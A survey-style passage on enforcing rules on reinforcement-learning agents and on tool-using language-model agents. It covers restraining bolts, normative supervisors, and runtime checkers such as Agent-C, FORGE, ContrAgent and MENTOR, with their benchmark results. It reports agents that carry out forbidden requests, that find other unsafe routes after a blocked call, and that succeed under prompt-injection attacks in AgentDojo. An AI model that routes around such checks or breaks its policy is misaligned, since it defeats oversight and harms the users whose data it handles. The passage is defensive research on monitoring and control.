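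Such a machine also can't express some rewards, because it has only finitely many states. It can count up to any fixed limit, but it can't keep an unlimited count of how often the robot has visited a room. *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a stronger kind of automaton, which adds a stack for memory.

### Restraining bolts

Reward machines are based on the assumption that the agent's designer also writes the rule, but these are often different people. For example, a building's owner may want to impose rules on a robot that somebody else built, and the rules may concern things the robot can't perceive.

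De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues (2018), in *Foundations for Restraining Bolts*, took their name for a solution from the devices that restrict droids in *Star Wars*. Their main example is a robot that serves drinks and snacks at a party. It perceives its own position and the locations of people and items, and it gets a reward for each delivery. The host adds a rule: serve exactly one drink and one snack to every person, and don't serve alcohol to minors. The robot can't recognise people, judge their ages or remember who has had what. The bolt is a separate program with its own sensors, and it holds an LTLf formula φ and a reward r. After each action, the following happens:

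1. The bolt observes its own features, which are each guest's identity, age and items received.
2. It uses them to update the automaton for φ.
3. It sends the learner the automaton's new state, and the extra reward r if the trace so far satisfies φ.

The learner therefore receives information about how far the rule has progressed, but not about what the rule refers to. Without the bolt, the robot learns only the shortest route for bringing an item to someone. In a simulation with two guests, the robot with the bolt learned to serve both correctly after about a minute of training. In another test, two agents with different abilities learned, using the same bolt, to remove the bricks in the video game Breakout from left to right.

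De Giacomo and colleagues prove that the learner can find an optimal policy from its own features and the automaton's state alone. One step of the proof assumes, without making it explicit, that once these are known, the current values of the hidden features don't affect what happens next. That is fine if each guest always sits at the same table, as in the experiment, because the robot can learn which table should get the beer. But if an adult and a child sometimes swap seats, the robot can't tell them apart before it serves them, however much it trains.

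De Giacomo and colleagues acknowledge that a bolt only discourages violations, both during training and afterwards. The agent may be unable to follow a rule, or its ordinary rewards may outweigh the extra rewards for following it. Proving that a trained policy obeys the rule would require a model of how the agent's actions affect the hidden features, which the method avoids building.

Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024), in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, change the method so that the agent minimises penalties for violating norms instead of maximising rewards for complying with them. This matters most for contrary-to-duty obligations, which apply when another obligation has been violated. If an agent receives a reward whenever it restores a file that it wrongly deleted, it has a reason to delete files. If it receives one penalty for deleting the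 file and another for failing to restore it, its best option is to leave the file alone, and its second best is to restore the file after deleting it. Neufeld and colleagues report that the new version handles these obligations in case studies, along with exceptions and deadlines.

### What a learner can't guarantee

Because rewards are awkward, many researchers have proposed giving the learner an LTL formula directly and having it maximise the probability of satisfying the formula. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) showed that the usual guarantees are impossible for most formulas under this approach.

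That guarantee has two tolerances, ε and δ, which the user can make as small as they like. With probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm must return a policy whose chance of satisfying the formula is within ε of the best possible. The number of environment steps it samples may grow only polynomially in 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions. Researchers call this "probably approximately correct", or PAC, learning.

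The counterexample is a pair of environments with three states each. In a disk version, the agent starts in g, where there is no backup. It wants to reach h, where there is one, and it can also end up in q, where the tape is ruined for good. It has two commands, and both usually time out and leave it in g:

| | Command a₁ | Command a₂ |
|---|---|---|
| First environment | leads to h with probability p | leads to q with probability p |
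| Second environment | leads to q with probability p | leads to h with probability p |

The formula is ◇h. In either environment, an agent that keeps using the right command succeeds with probability 1, and one that keeps using the wrong command succeeds with probability 0. The agent doesn't know which environment it is in, and a time-out tells it nothing. If it tries N commands in training, the probability that all of them time out is (1 − p)ᴺ. It can then only guess, and in at least one of the two environments the guess will be wrong at least half the time. To keep the failure rate below δ, the agent needs

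N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p).

With δ = 0.1, this is about 1,600 samples when p is one in a thousand and about 1.6 million when p is one in a million. Since the agent doesn't know p, no fixed number of samples is guaranteed to be enough.

A deadline would remove the problem. If the agent had only 100 steps and p were one in 100 million, even the right command would succeed with probability about one in a million, so choosing the wrong one would reduce the chance of success by at most that much. Without a deadline, the agent's success depends on an event it may never see in training.

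Yang and colleagues prove that the same problem affects every formula that isn't finitary. A formula is finitary if, for some fixed H, the first H steps of any trace settle whether the trace satisfies it. "Keep the thesis for the next 100 steps" is finitary, but □thesis, ◇below-90 and most other specifications that people want are not. When the researchers ran existing algorithms on the example, with p between 0.1 and 0.001, the number of samples needed for a 90% chance of a good policy rose as p fell.

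The theorem rules out a guarantee that holds in every environment, but a learner can still do well in ordinary ones. Extra information can restore the guarantee. For example, a known lower limit on the probability of every possible transition is enough. Another option is to approximate the formula with discounted rewards, which Yang and colleagues conjecture are learnable in this sense, though the agent then pursues a slightly different objective. A shield can enforce □¬stairwell without contradicting the theorem, because its designer supplies a model that lists every possible slide. But the designer is likely to leave out the same rare events that a learner is likely to miss, so shielding moves the difficulty from the learner to the designer.

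### What rewards and formulas can each express

Even if the agent has unlimited experience, the choice between a formula and a reward limits what the designer can ask for. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways of stating an objective. It counts one as at least as expressive as another if, in every environment, the first can produce every ranking of policies that the second can. The comparison uses whole rankings because training often stops before reaching the best policy, and the ranking then determines which imperfect policies training favours.

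There is a proof that LTL and reward machines can each express a task that the other can't. Suppose, for example, that an agent has to delete exactly one item, and its user would rather lose the cache than the logs, and the logs than the thesis. Rewards of 2, 1 and 0 express this ranking. If each action has a predictable result, each choice produces a single trace, and an LTL formula is either true or false on that trace, so the formula can sort the three choices into at most two levels.

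No discounted reward can rank policies the way the formula ◇backup does. An agent that makes a backup with probability x every minute, and otherwise waits, will eventually make one with probability 1 if x is above zero. The formula therefore ranks all policies with x above zero equally, and above the policy with x = 0, which never makes a backup. Under a discounted reward, the expected backup moves further into the future and counts for less as x shrinks, so the expected total approaches the total for x = 0. If all the policies with x above zero had the same total, it would have to equal the total for x = 0, and the reward could not rank them above the policy that never makes a backup. Adding a reward machine doesn't help, because the total still changes gradually with x.

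In this case the reward's limitation seems harmless and may be an advantage. A reward for making a backup still favours an agent that makes one at once, whereas the formula is satisfied equally by a backup tonight and one in a thousand years. A formalism's inability to express a ranking doesn't always matter, since the best policy may be the same anyway.

Some of the 17 formalisms can express everything that rewards and LTL can, but Subramani and colleagues suspect that nobody can optimise them efficiently in general. They also point out that many methods for learning rewards from human judgements train a model that scores one step at a time, which assumes that the task is Markovian. If people approve of deleting a thesis only after a backup, and the state doesn't record the backup, such a model can't represent what they want, however many judgements it receives.

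### When every action breaks a rule

Suppose the office robot may not block the fire door or enter the meeting room during a meeting. A meeting is under way, the robot is standing in the fire doorway, and the only way out is through the meeting room. It will break a rule whether it stays or moves. This position is outside the winning region, so no safe action is available for a shield to select.

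Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues (2022), in *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies*, describe a module for trained agents called a normative supervisor. Neufeld and colleagues list cases where no compliance is possible among the situations that it should handle, together with changing values and apparent contradictions between rules. It places a theorem prover between the policy and its actions:

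1. The supervisor translates the robot's present situation and the norms into a theory of defeasible deontic logic.
2. The prover determines which obligations and prohibitions follow from the theory.
3. The supervisor restricts the policy to actions that comply, and the policy picks the one that it values most.

The logic in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) has strict and defeasible rules, which work much like the strict rules and defaults in AOPL. It also has defeaters, which can block a conclusion without establishing its opposite. For example, during a fire alarm, a defeater could suspend the ban on entering the meeting room, which would give the robot a permissible way out of the doorway.

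If there is no such exception, the supervisor has to compare violations. Because the norms are separate rules, it can work out which ones each action would break and choose an action that breaks the fewest. This always gives an answer, but a plain count gives interrupting a meeting the same weight as blocking a fire door. The designer can add priorities or weights, but that brings back the problem of choosing them.

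A supervisor has an advantage over a restraining bolt when the rules change, because an administrator can edit the norms without retraining the policy. Neufeld and colleagues chose this logic partly because it makes the norms easy to change. Neufeld also uses the supervisor during training to address the question of which choices to punish, which designers usually settle by hand. The agent can then learn to avoid violations instead of relying on the supervisor to block them.

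If the supervisor checked only the present situation, it would not have kept the robot out of the doorway. Entering the doorway on the way to somewhere else broke no rule before the meeting started. A shield would have stopped the robot one cell earlier, provided its model allowed for a meeting to start while the robot was in the doorway.

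## Enforcing rules on agents built on language models

A checker like the normative supervisor can also stand between a language model and its tools, which are functions such as `backup` or `delete` that a surrounding program can run. The model receives the user's request in English and a list of tools. It answers with text for the user or with a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and gives its arguments. The program runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then writes its next answer.

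This loop needs no world model, goal formula or complete plan, so tests that inspect a whole plan in advance can't be applied. But the agent can change files or send messages only through tool calls, and a program can check each call against a policy before it runs. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) treats the model as an untrusted component that may attempt any action, and gives two conditions for guaranteeing that the policy is enforced. The checker has to intercept every relevant action before it takes effect, and the facts it receives about earlier events have to be accurate. A rule attached only to the disk agent's `delete` tool doesn't meet the first condition if the agent can also delete files through a general command line.

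An administrator could instead put the rules in the model's instructions. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle retail orders and airline bookings for simulated customers under a written policy. With no other control, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the policy in 93% of ordinary retail tasks but only 70% of airline tasks.

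### One call or the whole history

Many policy languages evaluate each call separately. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) give typical rules: refuse payments above a certain amount, allow only listed tools, or ask the user before any deletion. They place AgentSpec and Progent, two policy languages for language-model agents, in this group, although some such systems can also store information between calls. Authorization languages for ordinary software work similarly. Amazon's Cedar, for instance, allows or denies a request based on the user's identity and group memberships and the resource's attributes.

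Agent-C, the system that Kamath and colleagues built, has a `Forall` rule that tests calls one at a time. The closest it comes to the backup rule is

`Forall(delete(path = p), p != "thesis")`

which forbids deleting the thesis at any time. The call that deletes the thesis is the same text before the backup as after it, so a test of that text has to allow both or forbid both. A Cedar-style policy could allow the deletion if the file had an attribute "backed up", but then some other program has to keep that attribute correct. This is the same workaround as adding a no-breach fluent to a STRIPS model by hand.

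Agent-C also has rules about order, which can express the backup rule directly:

`Before(delete(path = p), True, b:backup(path = q), p == q && output(b) == "ok")`

Every call that deletes a path p must come after a call b that backed up p and reported success. `True` means the rule covers every deletion. The checker allows an agent to back up the thesis and then delete it, but stops an agent that deletes first, even if it plans to restore the folder a moment later.

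FORGE, the system of Palumbo and colleagues, stores the history as a graph that links each event to the later events it may have influenced. This matters when several agents work at once, because the order of entries in a log doesn't show which agent had seen what. Users write their policies in Datalog, a logical language for querying databases. Palumbo and colleagues have a rule that denies a protected action if it lacks an approval, and the same pattern gives a backup rule:

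- `Deny(a) :- Deletes(a, f), not Saved(a, f).`
- `Saved(e, f) :- BackupSucceeded(e, f).`
- `Saved(e, f) :- DependsOn(e, d), Saved(d, f).`

The symbol `:-` means "if" and the comma means "and". The last two lines search backwards through the graph for a successful backup of f, and the first line blocks the deletion if there isn't one.

FORGE adds a link wherever one event may have influenced another. Palumbo and colleagues regard extra links as erring on the side of caution, which is true for a rule that blocks emails influenced by secret files. But extra links can make a rule containing "not" less strict, because they could make one agent's approval count for another. Their policy for a drug-safety system avoids this by accepting only approvals given to the same instance of the agent.

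Two other systems use temporal logic on finite traces. They are ContrAgent, from Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, and MENTOR, from Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026), in *MENTOR*. In MENTOR's notation, the backup rule is

¬delete(f) W backed-up(f).

W ("weak until") is like U but doesn't require that a backup eventually happen. MENTOR tracks each f separately, so backing up one student's thesis doesn't let the agent delete another's.

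All these versions accept an old backup, even if the student has written three chapters since. One possible repair is to adapt a policy that Palumbo and colleagues tested with Copilot Chat, the coding assistant in the VS Code editor. The policy stops the agent from pushing code to a repository until security scans have covered every recent edit. A backup rule of the same form would require a backup made after the last edit. But it would cover only edits in the graph, so it would miss the student's, which she makes without the agent. Agent-C's rules can also call functions that read a tool's current state, and one such function could compare the tape with the folder. Kamath and colleagues assume that no other process changes this state, so the student could still lose a chapter if she saved her work between the comparison and the deletion.

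### Duties that come afterwards

Some rules require the agent to do something after an event, such as telling the owner whenever it has deleted a file. As Xiao and colleagues point out, FORGE's policies can require that something happened before a call, but not that something follows it. Agent-C has an `After` rule for this, and in ContrAgent the file-deletion rule is written □(deleted → ◇told).

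An unfinished trace can't violate this liveness property, so ContrAgent leaves the duty pending, reminds the model at the end of the session, and records a failure if the model still doesn't send the message. A stricter rule can require the message to be the agent's next action, so that the checker rejects every other call, but neither rule can make the model send it.

ContrAgent's rules are contracts, each with an assumption about the environment and a guarantee the agent must provide. The shield for the office robot stopped blocking anything once its model of the floor proved wrong. ContrAgent avoids this by checking the assumption and the guarantee separately, and it rejects any event that permanently violates either. If a tool's result breaks an assumption, ContrAgent can withhold the result from the model, though this doesn't undo what the tool has already done. Before an agent runs,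 ContrAgent also checks whether the contracts can all hold at once, and reports the smallest sets of rules that conflict.

### How Agent-C constrains generation

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. With open models, whose weights are public, Agent-C has access to these probabilities and can intervene while the model is still writing a call:

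1. The model writes the name of a tool. If it writes ordinary text instead, Agent-C checks whether the run may end there.
2. The model writes the arguments one at a time. Agent-C checks that each has the right type, such as a number where the tool expects one, and makes the model rewrite any that doesn't.
3. Agent-C looks up whatever the rules need to know about the tool's state and adds the complete call to the trace.
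4. A solver, which is a program that looks for values that make a formula true, determines whether any continuation of this trace satisfies all the rules. If one exists, the tool runs. Otherwise Agent-C discards the call, including the tool's name, and has the model try again.

After a fixed number of failures, Agent-C stops trying and adds an error message to the model's next input.

Commercial providers don't expose all the probabilities, so with their models Agent-C has to wait for a complete call and, if the call breaks a rule, prompt the model again from the start. When Kamath and colleagues compared the two methods on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, the agent completed more retail tasks and used 40% fewer output tokens when Agent-C discarded part of the text than when it prompted again (42% of tasks against 37%).

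The solver checks only that some acceptable continuation exists, because a stricter test would forbid too much. For example, if every opened file must later be closed, the agent must be allowed to open a file before closing it. But this test is weaker than a shield's. Suppose the agent must restart the mail server after stopping it, and may restart it only after the administrator approves. Agent-C would let the agent stop the server because the administrator might approve the restart, while a shield would block the stop because she might not. If the agent then tries to finish with the server still down, Agent-C ends the run with an error, and its proof of compliance covers only runs that end without an error.

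Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on 115 retail and 50 airline tasks. A task counts as completed only if the agent does what the customer needs without breaking the policy.

| Model and domain | Followed policy, no guard | Completed, no guard | Completed, Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, retail | 37.7% | 25.5% | 53.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 35.3% | 17.3% | 35.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
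| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5, retail | 91.9% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% | 38.0% | 42.8% |

With Agent-C, every model followed the policy in every run. This is roughly what the proof guarantees, so the result mainly confirms that the program works, and it depends on the team having formalized the policy correctly. The completion rates, which are more informative, doubled for Qwen3-32B and rose by 2 to 5 percentage points for the two stronger models, which had fewer violations to prevent.

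With Qwen3-32B, the agent completed slightly more airline tasks under AgentSpec (38.7%) than under Agent-C, but with AgentSpec it followed the policy in only 79% of runs. Agent-C also increased the average time for an ordinary task with that model from 333 to 480 seconds. Other checkers are much faster; ContrAgent added 0.16 milliseconds per call in one test.

The team also wrote 17 tasks for each domain in which the user asks for something the policy forbids. Without a guard, Sonnet 4.5 carried out the forbidden request in 29% of the retail runs and GPT-5 in 4%. With Agent-C, neither model carried out a forbidden request.

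### When nobody recorded the approval

For these tests, Kamath and colleagues had to add a tool to τ-bench that only records the user's approval. Without such a record, a rule that requires approval can't distinguish approved actions from unapproved ones. Kekatos and colleagues showed how much this matters by replaying other researchers' published logs through MonPoly, an existing runtime monitor, without running any agents themselves. MonPoly's language, metric first-order temporal logic, adds variables that range over data such as files and payees, and time limits such as "within 24 hours".

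They wrote five general rules, each requiring some form of approval before a risky kind of action. The five kinds are destroying data, switching off a protection, committing money, sending data outside, and operating or reconfiguring a device. The first rule is

□∀a (destructive(a) → ◆approved(a)),

where ◆ means "at some earlier time". The logs came from STAC, a collection of harmful chains of tool calls, and AgentDojo, a benchmark in which hostile text in an agent's inputs tries to redirect it.

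| Logs | Runs | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| STAC, harmful chains | 483 | 347 (71.8%) |
| AgentDojo, successful attacks on GPT-4o | 1,931 | 1,354 (70.1%) |
| AgentDojo, ordinary runs of GPT-4o | 123 | 36 (29.3%) |

Two other monitors flagged exactly the same 347 chains, so the monitors evidently applied the rules correctly. The problem lies in the logs, where the researchers found explicit approvals in none of the 6,899 AgentDojo runs and in only six of the STAC chains. Because ◆approved(a) is almost always false, the rules flag nearly every risky action, as a list of suspicious verbs would have. In AgentDojo's banking tasks, they flagged 97% of successful attacks but also 79% of ordinary runs, because ordinary banking often involves making payments.

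In AgentDojo, the user sends only one message, at the start of each run, and so cannot approve anything later. In τ-bench, the user speaks about seven times per run, and Kekatos and colleagues found clear permission before a change in 52.5% of 1,980 logs. Approvals can therefore appear in logs if the agent stops to ask for them.

A more specific rule can use information already in the logs. For the banking tasks, Kekatos and colleagues replaced the general rule about money with one that flags a transfer only if the payee doesn't appear in earlier account data. The new rule flagged 6 of 25 ordinary runs instead of 11, but it detected 70% of successful attacks instead of 79%. Because the transfer alone doesn't show whether the payee is new, the rule is reliable only if the recorded history is trustworthy.

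The 29.3% is a rate of alarms, not of failed tasks, and with only 123 ordinary runs the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 38%. Kekatos and colleagues consider the general rules suitable for choosing runs that a person should review, not for blocking calls automatically. If the rules were used for blocking, they would often act in time, since in 52% of the successful attacks on AgentDojo an alarm came before the final harmful call, and in another 18% at that call.

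### Finishing the task after a block

Blocking a call leaves the user's task unfinished, and the model still chooses the next action. Dantas and colleagues found that enforcement on τ-bench blocked 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. They call this the "verifier tax" and explain that the agents found other unsafe routes. In the disk example, an agent forbidden to delete the thesis might move it to a temporary folder that the system empties overnight.

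A checker that blocks 94% of unsafe actions can still protect far fewer than 94% of tasks. If an agent attempts ten unsafe actions during a task and each has an independent 6% chance of getting through, the checker stops all ten in only about 54% of tasks. Even those tasks count as failures unless the agent finds a safe way to finish them.

Dantas and colleagues call this the most consequential empirical finding in their review, but they note that it rests on a single study and needs independent replication. Most of their main claims have the lowest certainty rating. Other tests have found a much smaller loss, or a gain like the one with Agent-C.

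Palumbo and colleagues ran FORGE on τ²-Bench, a later version of the benchmark, with Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The average success rate rose from 74.7% to 81.5% on airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on retail tasks. On the airline tasks where FORGE blocked something, the success rate rose by 31 points, so agents can evidently recover from a refusal. However, Gemini's success rate on airline tasks fell slightly, from 82.5% to 81.0%. On AgentDojo, FORGE reduced the rate of successful attacks from 14.1% to 0.9%, but completion of ordinary tasks also fell, from 83.7% to 62.5%.

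ContrAgent did better on SOPBench, a set of customer-service tasks with explicit procedures. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, it raised the share of forbidden requests the agent correctly refused from 32% to 98%, while success on permitted requests went from 91% to 90%. A second language model that judged every call also reached 98% on forbidden requests, but success on permitted ones dropped to 24%. The forbidden and permitted requests are separate sets of tasks, so these scores don't directly measure how often the agent completes a task safely. ContrAgent grew out of software from Sponsio Labs, where two of the three authors also work.

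How much enforcing rules reduces task completion depends on which rules count. Xiao and colleagues checked old τ²-Bench logs and found that Claude 3.7 had broken a rule against writing to the user and calling a tool in the same turn in 97–99% of the tasks it completed successfully. If this rule is counted, almost no completions qualify as safe, though few customers would notice the violation. A rate of safe completion is therefore hard to interpret without a list of the rules used to calculate it.

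Anand and colleagues think that agents fail after being blocked partly because nobody tells them what to do instead. MENTOR turns a written manual into temporal formulas and treats them as a game between the agent and its environment. At each position, it marks the tools that would lead to a violation and those that would make progress towards an outstanding duty. An agent that tries to delete the thesis too early would see the rule it was about to break and a suggestion to call `backup` first. MENTOR also prevents the agent from finishing with a duty outstanding, up to a limit on the number of calls.

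Anand and colleagues measured how often an agent completed a task correctly in all five attempts. On SOPBench's banking tasks, listed in their paper as AgentOrca, MENTOR raised this rate from 0% to 76% for Llama 3.1 and from 37% to 80% for Qwen3. The gains were more uneven on MANTRA, a benchmark by the same team. GPT-5.4 mini rose from 34% to 61% on airline tasks, but Claude Haiku 4.5 rose only from 23% to 26% on retail tasks.

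A wrong formula is more dangerous when the checker also gives advice, because the checker may then direct the agent to a harmful action instead of just failing to stop one. In MENTOR, a language model writes the formulas and other models test them on examples. Anand and colleagues acknowledge that these tests don't prove that the formulas match the manual.

### Rules about actions and the agent's goals

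The policies in this section determine which calls may run. The goal comes from the user's request and the model's interpretation of it, and Kekatos and colleagues note that their monitors neither observe nor constrain the model's reasoning. Suppose one agent's goal is to free disk space and another's is to get rid of the thesis. Both back up the folder and then delete it, so their traces are identical, and any checker that uses only the trace must give both agents the same verdict. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues define a goal as something an agent puts effort into bringing about. By that definition, the backup rule isn't a goal of either agent.

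An agent's response to a blocked call provides some evidence about its goals. By Bratman's tests, an agent that intends something tries again when it fails. If the disk agent responds to a blocked deletion by clearing the cache and the logs, it was probably trying to free space. If it keeps trying to remove the thesis after the disk has reached 88%, it may want something else. In the drug-safety system, FORGE blocked 40 requests for data, and the agents then asked for the approval they lacked and tried again. This fits an agent that wants the data and will follow the procedure to get it. But repeated attempts can also be a sign of confusion. Anand and colleagues saw agents make the same blocked call repeatedly, often because they had no guidance on how to proceed. An administrator should probably read the log of refusals, but shouldn't treat it as a record of intentions.

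MENTOR comes closest to giving an agent a goal, since its formulas can require a result, such as a confirmed booking, before the agent may finish. But the commitment is the checker's rather than the agent's, and it is nearly what Rao and Georgeff call blind commitment. If the user changes their mind and no formula covers cancellation, MENTOR still blocks the agent from finishing until it makes the booking or runs out of calls. Anand and colleagues don't intend MENTOR for tasks that involve talking to people, where cancellations would be most common.

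To protect the thesis, an administrator would prefer a rule about the result, forbidding any call that leaves no copy on disk or tape. This rule would cover deleting, overwriting and moving the folder, regardless of the tool's name or the agent's goal. But Agent-C reads a tool's state just before the call, and FORGE's facts describe the proposed call, the people involved and earlier events. Neither predicts what the call will do. To enforce the rule in advance, the checker would need a world model that accurately describes every tool's effects.
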